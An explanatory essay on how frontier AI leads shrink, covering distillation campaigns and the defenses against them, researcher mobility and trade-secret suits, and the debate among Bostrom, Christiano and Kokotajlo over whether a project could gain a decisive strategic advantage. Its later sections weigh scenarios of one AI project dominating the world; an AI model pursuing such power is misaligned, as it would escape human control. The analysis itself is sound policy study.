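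In April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum and the Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of word fragments from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

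The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and contend that DeepSeek used it to train both V3 and R1. That contradicts DeepSeek's account. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, told the Senate committee that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but that distillation is far from the only reason for their progress (Toner, 2026). In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urged policymakers to work out how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models because of it.

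### How much time distillation saves

Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, though it can save far more on a narrow skill such as competition mathematics. He bases the guess partly on models distilled from R1 and on Olmo 3, and partly on OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

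By the rough formula for the lag between leader and follower, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by about nine months, assuming that the compute needed to match a given capability falls 20-fold a year. If distillation cuts the compute that follower needs to a third, the lag drops to a little under five months. The real saving is probably smaller, because the 20-fold figure already includes whatever followers gained from distillation in the past.

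Assuming 10,000 word fragments per exchange, Ho estimates that MiniMax's alleged exchanges came to about 100 billion fragments, 25 times what DeepSeek used to train R1's students. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who studies how developers train language models, thinks that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's alleged February total was only 1.5 billion fragments. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion, about a tenth of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, but an exchange can be much shorter than 10,000 fragments.

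Even a follower with plenty of data still has most of the work to do. It first needs a strong base model, which takes most of the compute. Lambert also argues that models need large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, so a follower still has to build practice problems, grading software and the computer systems to run them. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other tasks, which would make a follower look closer to the frontier than it is.

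Anthropic argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look like a failure of chip controls when that progress depends on American models. It adds that the controls limit distillation, because training on millions of answers also requires chips. Both points can be true even if distillation accounts for only a few months of the gap.

### Models that rivals can't query

Rivals can distill a model only if they can get its outputs. In the 117 days between OpenAI's announcement of o3 and its release, outsiders could see its scores but couldn't train on its answers. If a leading company used a new model only internally, rivals couldn't distill it and would have to rely on published research, rumors and former employees.

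Evidence from 2026 suggests that limited access to the strongest models constrained distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that only one of the misuse cases it described, a distillation campaign, involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to extract cyberattack skills from Fable, found its defenses too hard to get past, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6, which had been out for four or five months. Distilling an older model can help a developer catch up only to the frontier at the time of that model's release.

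### The defenses of 2026

The oldest defense is hiding the chain of thought, which OpenAI has done since o1. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports how often simulated attackers could recover reasoning that a model had produced earlier. The attackers succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

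In February Anthropic described programs that look for signs of distillation in its traffic, stricter checks on the kinds of account that distillers used most, and agreements to share information with other companies. It added another safeguard when it released Fable 5 in June. If Fable's safety programs flag a request as distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*.

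Users objected to another safeguard, which applied to work on developing frontier language models without notifying them. Anthropic apologized and admitted that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Paying customers who do legitimate AI research can resemble distillers, and a company loses their trust when it quietly gives them worse answers.

In October 2026, Anthropic estimated from early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*). The Straits Times reported that the drop was in fragments of Claude's reasoning and that Anthropic put its false alarm rate below 0.1 percent (*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and accused Z.ai of trying to distill Claude while developing GLM-5.3.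 Z.ai did not immediately respond.

A cut that large may still leave enough data to be useful. MiniMax would have had about 10 billion fragments if it had collected 90 percent less, and about 1 billion if it had collected 99 percent less. DeepSeek trained R1's students on about 4 billion, and *s1* used only a thousand examples. But those projects mostly taught mathematics and similar skills to models that were well prepared to learn them. Teaching a model to carry out long programming jobs probably takes much more data, so the cut may matter more there.

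There is little direct evidence that the defenses have slowed anyone. Tom's Hardware cites a report in The Information that hidden reasoning has become a problem for DeepSeek. But American officials tightened the rules on renting chips in the same months, so either change could explain a delay at a Chinese company. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the copies much worse.

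Kimi K3.1 Pro's release on November 4, about two months behind the frontier, doesn't show whether the new defenses work. It came only 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, so Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data before the defenses could have had much effect.

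## Researchers who move between companies

Safeguards against distillation can stop a rival from collecting a model's answers, but not from hiring the people who built the model. Those people know how it works and which ideas failed, and companies seldom publish their failures. Industrial firms learned from each other's former staff long before AI, and one of the best-known cases is more than two centuries old.

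### Samuel Slater's spinning mill

The English inventor Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a machine for spinning cotton thread, in 1769. Pairs of rollers grip a loose strand of cotton, and each pair turns faster than the one before. If the last pair turns six times as fast as the first, the strand comes out six times as long and a sixth as thick. A spindle then twists it into thread. The distance between the pairs has to suit the cotton. If they are too close together, two pairs grip the same fiber and tear it, and if they are too far apart, the strand falls to pieces.

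Britain banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled textile workers. Samuel Slater left for New York anyway in 1789, aged 21, after more than six years as an apprentice to Arkwright's former partner Jedediah Strutt. He carried no drawings. In Rhode Island the merchant Moses Brown already owned spinning frames that American craftsmen had modeled on Arkwright's, but he couldn't get them to work properly.

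Slater arrived knowing the proportions of the machines and the order in which cotton had to pass through them, and he had experience running a mill. The machines themselves had to be built in the village of Pawtucket. A local woodworker built the frames, a family of blacksmiths forged the iron parts, and Slater reused some pieces of Brown's old machines. By one early account, the machine that combed the fibers kept clogging until he and the woodworker changed the angle of its wire teeth. In December 1790, about 11 months after he reached Pawtucket, Slater was spinning cotton by water power.

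That was 21 years after Arkwright's patent, but technical difficulty explains only a little of the delay. The colonies fought a war of independence in those years, and few Americans tried to build such machines before the mid-1780s. Slater also started with just 72 spindles, when a typical British mill of Arkwright's kind had about a thousand. Brown's own results are a more useful comparison, because he failed with the machines alone and then succeeded within a year with Slater's help.

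Brunner, Mond got similar help with synthetic ammonia from the two engineers who sold it BASF's drawings, but the company still needed more than two years. Village craftsmen could make the parts of a water frame, but few firms anywhere could make a vessel that held hot hydrogen at 200 atmospheres. How much a newcomer's knowledge speeds up copying therefore depends on what the new employer can already make or buy.

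### Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta could buy nearly anything it needed to train a language model, and its Llama 3.1 405B tied with the best closed models in 2024. But Meta was not among the six rivals that quickly followed o1 with reasoning models, and its next model family, Llama 4, was poorly received (Reuters, 2025).

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*. As part of the deal, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. At the end of the month Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had signed four OpenAI researchers in one day. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then sent staff a memo naming 11 recruits and their earlier work. Siegler's *Zuck's Eleven* reproduces the memo from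 a copy CNBC obtained. The table lists some of the recruits, with details from the memo, The Decoder and Fortune.

| Recruit | Previous employer | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought; o-series reasoning models |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, o1 |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o4-mini |
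| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Gemini, Chinchilla |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Software engineering; earlier, more than a decade at Meta |

At least four of the six had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. In July Meta made Zhao chief scientist of the new division. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had listed him among more than 20 "foundational researchers" on o1, and that he was one of more than a dozen OpenAI employees to join Meta's AI unit in two months.

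We know less about how much Meta paid than about whom it hired. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta had offered his employees bonuses of $100 million, and eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* describes signing bonuses of "up to" that amount. Altman was trying to keep his staff at the time, and we can't tell from either figure what anyone accepted. Even if a dozen people had each received $100 million, the total would have been $1.2 billion, far less than Zuckerberg was promising to spend on data centers. Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025) puts that spending at hundreds of billions of dollars.

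Meta released Muse Spark, the new division's first model, on April 8, 2026, a little over nine months after Fortune's report. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 155.1, compared with 157.7 for the best model available that day, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, though their error ranges overlap. Two models released on February 5 scored slightly higher than Muse Spark, and one released on December 11, 2025 scored slightly lower, so Muse Spark was two to four months behind the first models to reach its level. Two weeks after Muse Spark came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

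### People or chips

The day before Muse Spark came out, Epoch AI's Anson Ho wrote that the results of Meta's hiring spree were still to be seen. The release only partly showed whether Meta's recovery was due to the people it hired or the chips it owned, because Meta changed several things at once.

Compute alone doesn't explain the timing well. Meta had plenty of chips for both Llama 3.1 and the disappointing Llama 4, so something else must have gone wrong in between, and new people are an obvious candidate for what fixed it. Chips weren't enough for xAI either, as its Grok 4 scored below GPT-5 despite a larger training run.

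Meta probably already knew the basic recipe for a reasoning model when it signed the OpenAI researchers, because DeepSeek had published one five months earlier, in January 2025. Alibaba and others had also already built reasoning models without a group of o1's developers on staff. The new hires could have contributed knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments to skip and what tends to break when a training run gets much larger. Similarly, Brown's craftsmen could in principle have used trial and error to learn most of what Slater knew.

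A recruit's knowledge of a former employer also becomes outdated. The researchers who left OpenAI for Meta in June 2025 knew OpenAI's plans up to that date, but OpenAI had worked for nine more months by the time Meta released Muse Spark. They could help Meta rebuild what OpenAI had when they left. After that, Meta depended on their skill rather than on what they remembered from OpenAI.

Ho also mentions researchers who moved from OpenAI to Mistral, which has never reached the frontier. This is some evidence that hiring the people isn't enough without the chips, but the comparison is weak because Mistral never hired on Meta's scale.

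Most plausibly, Meta's compute was necessary for Muse Spark and the hires made better use of it, perhaps saving several months. But this is one company, and nobody outside it knows what the old team would have produced by April 2026 with the same chips and DeepSeek's paper. Meta also had nearly a year after Llama 4 to fix its mistakes.

### Why California can't hold them

Employers in many places use a *non-compete clause*, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, has treated such clauses as void since 1872, with narrow exceptions.

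In some American states other than California, a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job, and ask a court to step in before anything has leaked. California courts reject this argument because it would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-compete clauses, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by a partner at Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specializes in such cases. The courts also hold that merely possessing a trade secret isn't misuse, so the former employer has to show that somebody improperly acquired, disclosed or used it.

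Britain is more permissive about non-compete clauses. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to bind some of its British staff for up to a year. When open-weight models trail the leading models by four to eight months, a year is long enough for most of what a researcher knows to become public or obsolete.

It is hard to tell whether non-compete rules affect how knowledge spreads, because states rarely change them at random, and having many technology firms may itself influence which rules a state chooses. A change in Michigan came close to an experiment. The state had banned the enforcement of non-compete clauses for decades until 1985, when legislators replaced an old antitrust law and repealed the ban along with it, apparently without meaning to. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming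 (2009) tracked inventors through their patents, counting a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different firm. They compared Michigan's inventors with those in states that still did not enforce the clauses. After the change, Michigan inventors' mobility fell by about 8 percent relative to the others. The drop was largest for inventors with skills specific to their firm and for specialists in narrow fields.

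Leading AI researchers are specialists too, so the effect on them could be larger than 8 percent. But the study counts only moves, and an inventor can change jobs without teaching the new employer anything. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei come closer to measuring the spread of knowledge in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023). They used every change in state non-compete law between 1991 and 2014 and found that an average-sized tightening of enforcement cut patenting by 16 to 19 percent over the following ten years. They conclude that the loss from slower movement of people and fewer new firms outweighed any gain from firms doing more research because their staff could no longer leave with the results.

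Patents are an imperfect guide to AI because companies keep much of their AI work secret. The results still suggest that California's rule speeds up copying, but nobody has measured by how much for AI companies.

### Trade-secret suits

Since they can't stop an employee from leaving, companies have gone to court over what the employee took along. The main AI cases so far are:

| Case | Allegation | Latest reported step |
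|---|---|---|
| xAI v. OpenAI, September 2025 | OpenAI recruited eight xAI employees, two of whom took source code or other secrets | A judge dismissed the suit for good in June 2026; xAI has appealed |
| Scale AI v. Mercor, September 2025 | A Scale manager took more than 100 documents while talking to a competitor | Mercor denied wanting the documents |
| Apple v. OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI gathered Apple's hardware secrets through job candidates and new staff | OpenAI agreed in October not to use the disputed information, and countersued in November |

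xAI's suit came closest to the question of how training methods spread. It said that Xuechen Li, an engineer, had uploaded its entire code base to a personal account, and that another departing employee had copied source code to his own device. xAI also sued Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing. In September 2025 his lawyers accepted a temporary restraining order, and they worried aloud about a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The order kept Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Beck Reed Riden's article points out that this early victory hurt xAI later, since an engineer who never started at OpenAI could hardly have put the files to use there.

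Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again with a narrower claim about a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, and so wanted to learn how xAI had built Grok 4. Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, reports that Lin dismissed this version in June without allowing another. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that if the claim were allowed, any employer who did so might face a lawsuit. In August xAI asked a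 federal appeals court to reverse the dismissal, arguing that Lin had misapplied the law and set an impossibly high standard, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

If the ruling stands, companies can still legally learn a lot about a rival from job interviews. Candidates can't share confidential details, but they can describe the kind of problem they solved, and an experienced interviewer may need little more than that.

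The other two suits have less to do with models. Scale AI's suit concerned customer strategy. A Mercor co-founder told Axios that the manager had the files in a personal drive that Mercor had never opened. He said Mercor had offered to have them destroyed, which Scale said would destroy evidence. Apple's suit is about devices. Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* describes Apple's claims that OpenAI staff used a stolen laptop and a login flaw to reach Apple's files, and asked candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It alleges in its counterclaims that an employee who spent six months at OpenAI went back to Apple with more than a hundred confidential files. Apple says it found no evidence of this. OpenAI also objects to a rule that bars former Apple staff from recruiting their old colleagues for a year.

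A stolen component can turn up in a competitor's product, but stolen training code leaves much less trace in a model. The finished parameters don't show which company's code helped to produce them, and even a model's developers can't fully explain how its parameters work. Courts sometimes infer theft from how quickly a rival developed its technology. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a former executive's new company demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after an employee left the executive's previous company. An expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time, and the court found this persuasive enough to grant an injunction.

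That inference is much harder for a court to make about language models, because imitation lags as short as four months are normal across the industry.

### Which way people move

We can't tell from this whether mobility narrows the gap between leaders and followers, because the front-runner can replace each researcher who leaves with one from elsewhere. Ho makes this point about companies with little compute. Researchers leave the richest laboratories for poorer ones, but they also move the other way, and universities, which have even less compute, supply the big companies with many of their staff.

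Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Ho guesses that pay is part of the reason. He estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high. Access to chips is probably another reason, since a researcher with more of them can test more ideas. Moves between companies in the San Francisco Bay Area spread know-how mainly among companies that already have a lot of compute.

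Figures on moves between laboratories are incomplete, and those from lawsuits come from parties with an interest in the outcome. OpenAI says that 400 people have left Apple for OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, but that figure includes hardware engineers as well as any who work on models. The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, has a more useful comparison. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse.

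Researchers don't always move to the company with the most compute. Anthropic had less than OpenAI in 2025, though far more than companies like MiniMax and Z.ai. Meta was behind in capability that year but had far more money than most of its competitors. Both Anthropic and Meta could offer high pay and large-scale experiments, which a typical open-weight developer can't. If xAI's allegation was right, even OpenAI, which invented the reasoning model, was trying to learn about reinforcement learning from a younger rival's staff within a year of releasing o1.

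The movement of researchers between companies mostly helps the rich ones keep up with one another, including a rich one that has fallen behind, and probably does less for the Chinese and open-weight developers that trail them. It may be part of why the lead at the frontier has changed hands so often. It would matter more if a front-runner found a valuable method and neither published it nor sold access to the resulting model, because rivals would then have few other ways to learn how it worked. OpenAI credited more than 20 people with laying the foundations of o1. To protect a secret known to that many employees, a company has to persuade them all to stay, or at least to keep quiet, and in California it can't use non-compete clauses to stop them from joining a rival.

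## What a lead of a few months is worth

A front-runner that can't hold on to its staff or hide its results will usually have a few months before rivals catch up. In Yudkowsky's scenario of a self-improving AI, a lead of seven days is enough to give the leader a lot of power. Others think even a year might not be enough.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most that a lead could bring, which he called a *decisive strategic advantage*. A developer has one if its technology and other strengths would let it dominate the whole world. Katja Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to the book's chapter on the subject, that Bostrom treats whether the developer would use that power as a separate question. Most of the argument has been about this extreme case, but a smaller lead can still be valuable, since it can win customers or give software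 companies time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tools.

### Rivals that lack only the piece

Imagine two companies whose models both score 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and gain 15 points a year. One of them finds a training method that adds 20 points at once, and the other needs four months to copy it. In those four months both gain five points by ordinary progress, so the first company reaches 185 and the second reaches 165. Then the second company adds the method and also reaches 185, which erases the first company's 20-point lead.

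Fast copying weakens the missing-piece argument only among rivals that already have the other components. A company without a strong base model or enough chips may hear of the method on the same day, but it first has to build everything the method improves, just as the Soviet Union had to build reactors after it obtained the plans for the bomb. A sudden jump could therefore leave three or four companies level with one another and far ahead of everyone else.

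Christiano made the general case against a decisive lead in a guest contribution to Grace's guide. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime alliance. A small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group will also usually sell its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. Selling is less attractive in a war, since it could arm the enemy, but Christiano expected allies to share technology until at most a handful of factions were left.

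He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He added that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. That budget is now out of date. Zuckerberg alone has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the same output. That is still an enormous jump, but comparing one company with a large country is no longer absurd.

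Christiano did see one way for a small company to gain a lot of power quickly. If capacity for AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He thought this fairly unlikely, because investors and governments would probably see the change coming and bid for the same resources.

The economist Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, doubted that there was a single piece to find. In a passage that Grace quotes from his debate with Yudkowsky, he said he had never seen the choice of architecture, a system's overall design, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He thought getting many details right mattered much more in most big systems. If Hanson is right, a lead consists of many small improvements, and a rival can copy some, rediscover others and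 do without the rest.

AlphaFold 2 and o1 count against Hanson's claim about size, because each made a large jump through a new design or training method. But rivals copied most of both advances within months, which supports Christiano's argument about spreading. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano has replaced Hanson as the main defender of the view that AI will advance gradually.

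The case for quick sharing relies on a weak assumption, that a new method helps every company equally. Ho, of Epoch AI, notes that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. His example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A rival with smaller training runs could copy such a method perfectly and still gain much less from it than the front-runner did.

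### Progress during the lag

Bostrom replied to this kind of argument by considering how far AI could advance before a rival catches up. According to Grace's summary, he found that front-runners in past technological races led by a few months to a few years. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, a lead of that length would let one project finish the transition before the next one started. Even if the second project started in time, the first could come out decisively ahead, because a short delay leaves a project far behind when progress keeps accelerating.

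Bostrom also doubted that stolen secrets would help much. One reader of the guide took him to mean that a group with access to a rival's code would still need months to change its approach, and asked why it couldn't just run the code. Another reader suggested that the group might be slow to accept that its own technology was losing, or that its computers might not suit the code.

Yudkowsky replied that even if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows the most doesn't pull further and further ahead, because discoveries soon cross borders. An AI that improves itself might keep its discoveries inside one project, and then nothing would hold that project to its neighbors' pace.

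Both replies depend on the same simple relation:

capability gap = rate of progress × lag

The frontier has recently advanced about 15 index points a year, so a follower that repeats the leader's progress four months later is about 5 points behind (15 × 4/12).

Now suppose that progress becomes three times faster. The gap depends on whether copying speeds up as well.

| Rate of progress, points a year | Lag | Gap in points |
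|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 months | 5 |
| 45 | 4 months | 15 |
| 45 | 2⅔ months | 10 |
| 45 | 1⅓ months | 5 |

If the lag stays at four months, the follower falls 15 points behind, which is a year of progress at today's pace. If copying also becomes three times faster, the gap is the same as before. In the third row, half of the four-month lag shrinks to a third of its length and the other half doesn't change.

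The third row seems the most realistic, because AI wouldn't speed up every step of copying equally. AI can already write and debug much of the code a rival needs, but it can do less to speed up chip manufacturing or connecting data centers to power. How soon rivals learn that something is possible depends mostly on when the leader announces it, and how soon they learn the method depends partly on when the leader's employees talk or change jobs. A rival's own AI would also be weaker than the leader's, so it would help less.

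Suppose that the new method in the earlier example of two companies also makes its owner's research three times faster. After four months, the first company has gained 15 more points and stands at 195. The second has gained five, adds the method, and stands at 185. Both companies now have the 20-point jump, but the first still leads by 10 points because its research was faster while it alone had the method. So the two sides can agree about how fast rivals copy and still disagree about the outcome, because they disagree about how much the method speeds up further progress.

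### Kokotajlo's argument and the flaw he found

In 2019, Kokotajlo tried to work out how long a lead an AI project would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He accepted Christiano's forecast that AI would transform the economy much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that one project could still gain such an advantage, and put the chance at 30 percent or more.

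Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane facing planes 30 years older could keep shooting them down until it ran out of ammunition. If a 30-year lead would have been enough then, a 3-year lead should be enough when everything happens 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead when it happens 100 times faster. Kokotajlo admitted that he was not a historian. The claim is also hard to test, because the great powers kept one another in check and none of them ever got 30 years ahead.

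To show how a project could get so far ahead, he imagined several projects that each discover ideas and either publish them or keep them private. Every project can use the public ideas and its own private ones, so the project with the most private ideas has the most to work with, even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total. If it discovers ideas a little faster than the runner-up, its lead grows.

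Leaks and spies would reduce the lead, but Kokotajlo expected people to leak and spy only slightly more often than they already did, no matter how fast the technology advanced. He also doubited that a project would have to give its ideas away to earn money, since investors and parent companies can be patient. He noted that DeepMind was then losing its owner about a billion dollars a year.

The leader's rivals could try to unite against it. Kokotajlo thought that they would find it harder to share AI research than to organize a trade embargo, because research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that succeeded would itself be a project with a decisive advantage.

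His scenario contains a small arithmetic problem. The leader starts a year ahead, spies and leaks cut the lead to six months, and he equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months equals 5 to 50 years. At the slower speed, the lead would fall far short of the 30 years he thought necessary.

Kokotajlo found the larger flaw himself a few months later. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone starts to discover ideas ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many private ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

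He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows slightly and the time between them shrinks sharply.

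When research speeds up, a lead can grow in ideas but shrink in time. In a made-up example, a leader has 200 ideas and a follower has 100. The follower gains 100 a year, so it is a year behind. Then research speeds up everywhere. Over the next year, both projects pick up 900 public ideas, the leader finds 100 of its own and the follower finds 50. The leader now has 1,200 ideas and the follower has 1,050, so the lead has grown from 100 ideas to 150. But the follower now gains 950 ideas a year, so it is only about two months behind.

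Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He had first let the rate of progress in the gap formula rise while the lag stayed the same, but a lag can't be assumed to stay the same when most progress comes from ideas that are open to all.

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it, and that leads of that size were common. He also thought a single corporation might succeed if it did about 30 percent of the important research at the start of the transition. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't expect a company to do so. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a government, because it could use its technology to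 help it gain control of one through lobbying and activism.

One reader asked whether the ability to dominate others depends on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo thought it might, and wished someone could find data to settle the question. In the example above, the leader gained 50 ideas on its rival, but went from having twice as many to only 14 percent more. If the contest depended on general productivity, the percentage would probably matter more. If a single private idea could disable an enemy's missiles, neither figure would matter much.

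*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI could give one state a decisive military advantage only if it improved that state's capability extremely fast or in one leap. If the improvement were gradual, other states could run their own projects and keep roughly level. The AI would also have to remove a nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate. The United States had no nuclear-armed rival when it built the atomic bomb, and its monopoly still lasted only four years.

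### AI that speeds up its owner's research

In Kokotajlo's example, the leader loses its lead because most of its new ideas come from outside. If a company's own AI made most of its discoveries, public ideas would erode its lead less.

A frontier company can use more copies of better models for its own research than its competitors can, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Ho, of Epoch AI, calls this a wildcard in the competition between rich and poor AI companies. In April 2026, he thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet large enough to affect the competition, and he expected that to change within a few years.

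There are signs that the pace has since picked up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He is in a good position to know, but what he sees inside one company doesn't show whether followers are catching up, keeping pace or falling behind.

Two things make it harder for a lead to grow. Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and experiments already use most of an AI company's compute, so a thousand of them could spend much of their time waiting for chips. Frontier companies also sell the models that speed up research, so rivals can benefit from them too. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software.

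Bostrom's *crossover* is the moment when an AI starts to contribute more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does. Grace reasoned that if the leader is improving very quickly before then, the rest of the world is probably improving quickly too, because most of the leader's improvement still comes from outside.

The measured gaps between open-weight models and the frontier haven't clearly changed yet. But a company that used a new model only for its own research could gain a lead that wouldn't appear in any public index.

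### Scarce compute

Rivals can copy a method much more easily than they can copy a data center. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much compute, rather than being a few months ahead in research. He expects compute to turn increasingly into labor as AI improves. More chips let a country run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and later put more AI workers into the economy or, if necessary, the military.

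A country could lose its lead of a few months and still keep much of its advantage, because a rival that matches its best model may not be able to do as much with it. If China matched the best American model tomorrow, it could run only about a ninth as many copies, assuming both countries used their chips equally well.

Anthropic likewise calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models, though it also campaigns for the export controls that protect the American lead. Chinese companies have not yet passed the frontier, which also suggests that compute matters most.

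On the other hand, a tenfold difference in compute has been worth only about seven to ten months. The American advantage in compute could also shrink if export controls failed. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep competing. If four American companies shared the American total equally, each would have little more than twice as much as a single Chinese project. Compute also does little to protect the leading American companies from one another, since they keep trading first place.

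### Models that rivals can't use

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview without making it generally available. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the model's full cyberattack functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios. Such restrictions keep dangerous tools from attackers, but they also make distillation harder, as Ho had warned.

*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. The article compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another to escape the wind. Besides distilling American models, they can adopt methods that American companies have shown to save compute, buy the same training data and practice problems later at a lower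 price, read blog posts, and hear gossip from San Francisco parties.

Withholding a model from the public removes some of these benefits, but rivals still learn from the announcement that such a model is possible. A company could hide that too by saying nothing, but it would lose the publicity. Kokotajlo's review lists a reputation as the leader among the things that help a project stay ahead, because it attracts talent and investment.

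A company that withholds its best work also loses revenue, and may fall behind competitors that sell theirs and spend the money on research. Grace gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who could reasonably have seen it as a way to gain enormous power but would probably have been wrong to keep it secret. Unlike that inventor, a modern developer can sell a weaker or restricted version and use the full model itself.

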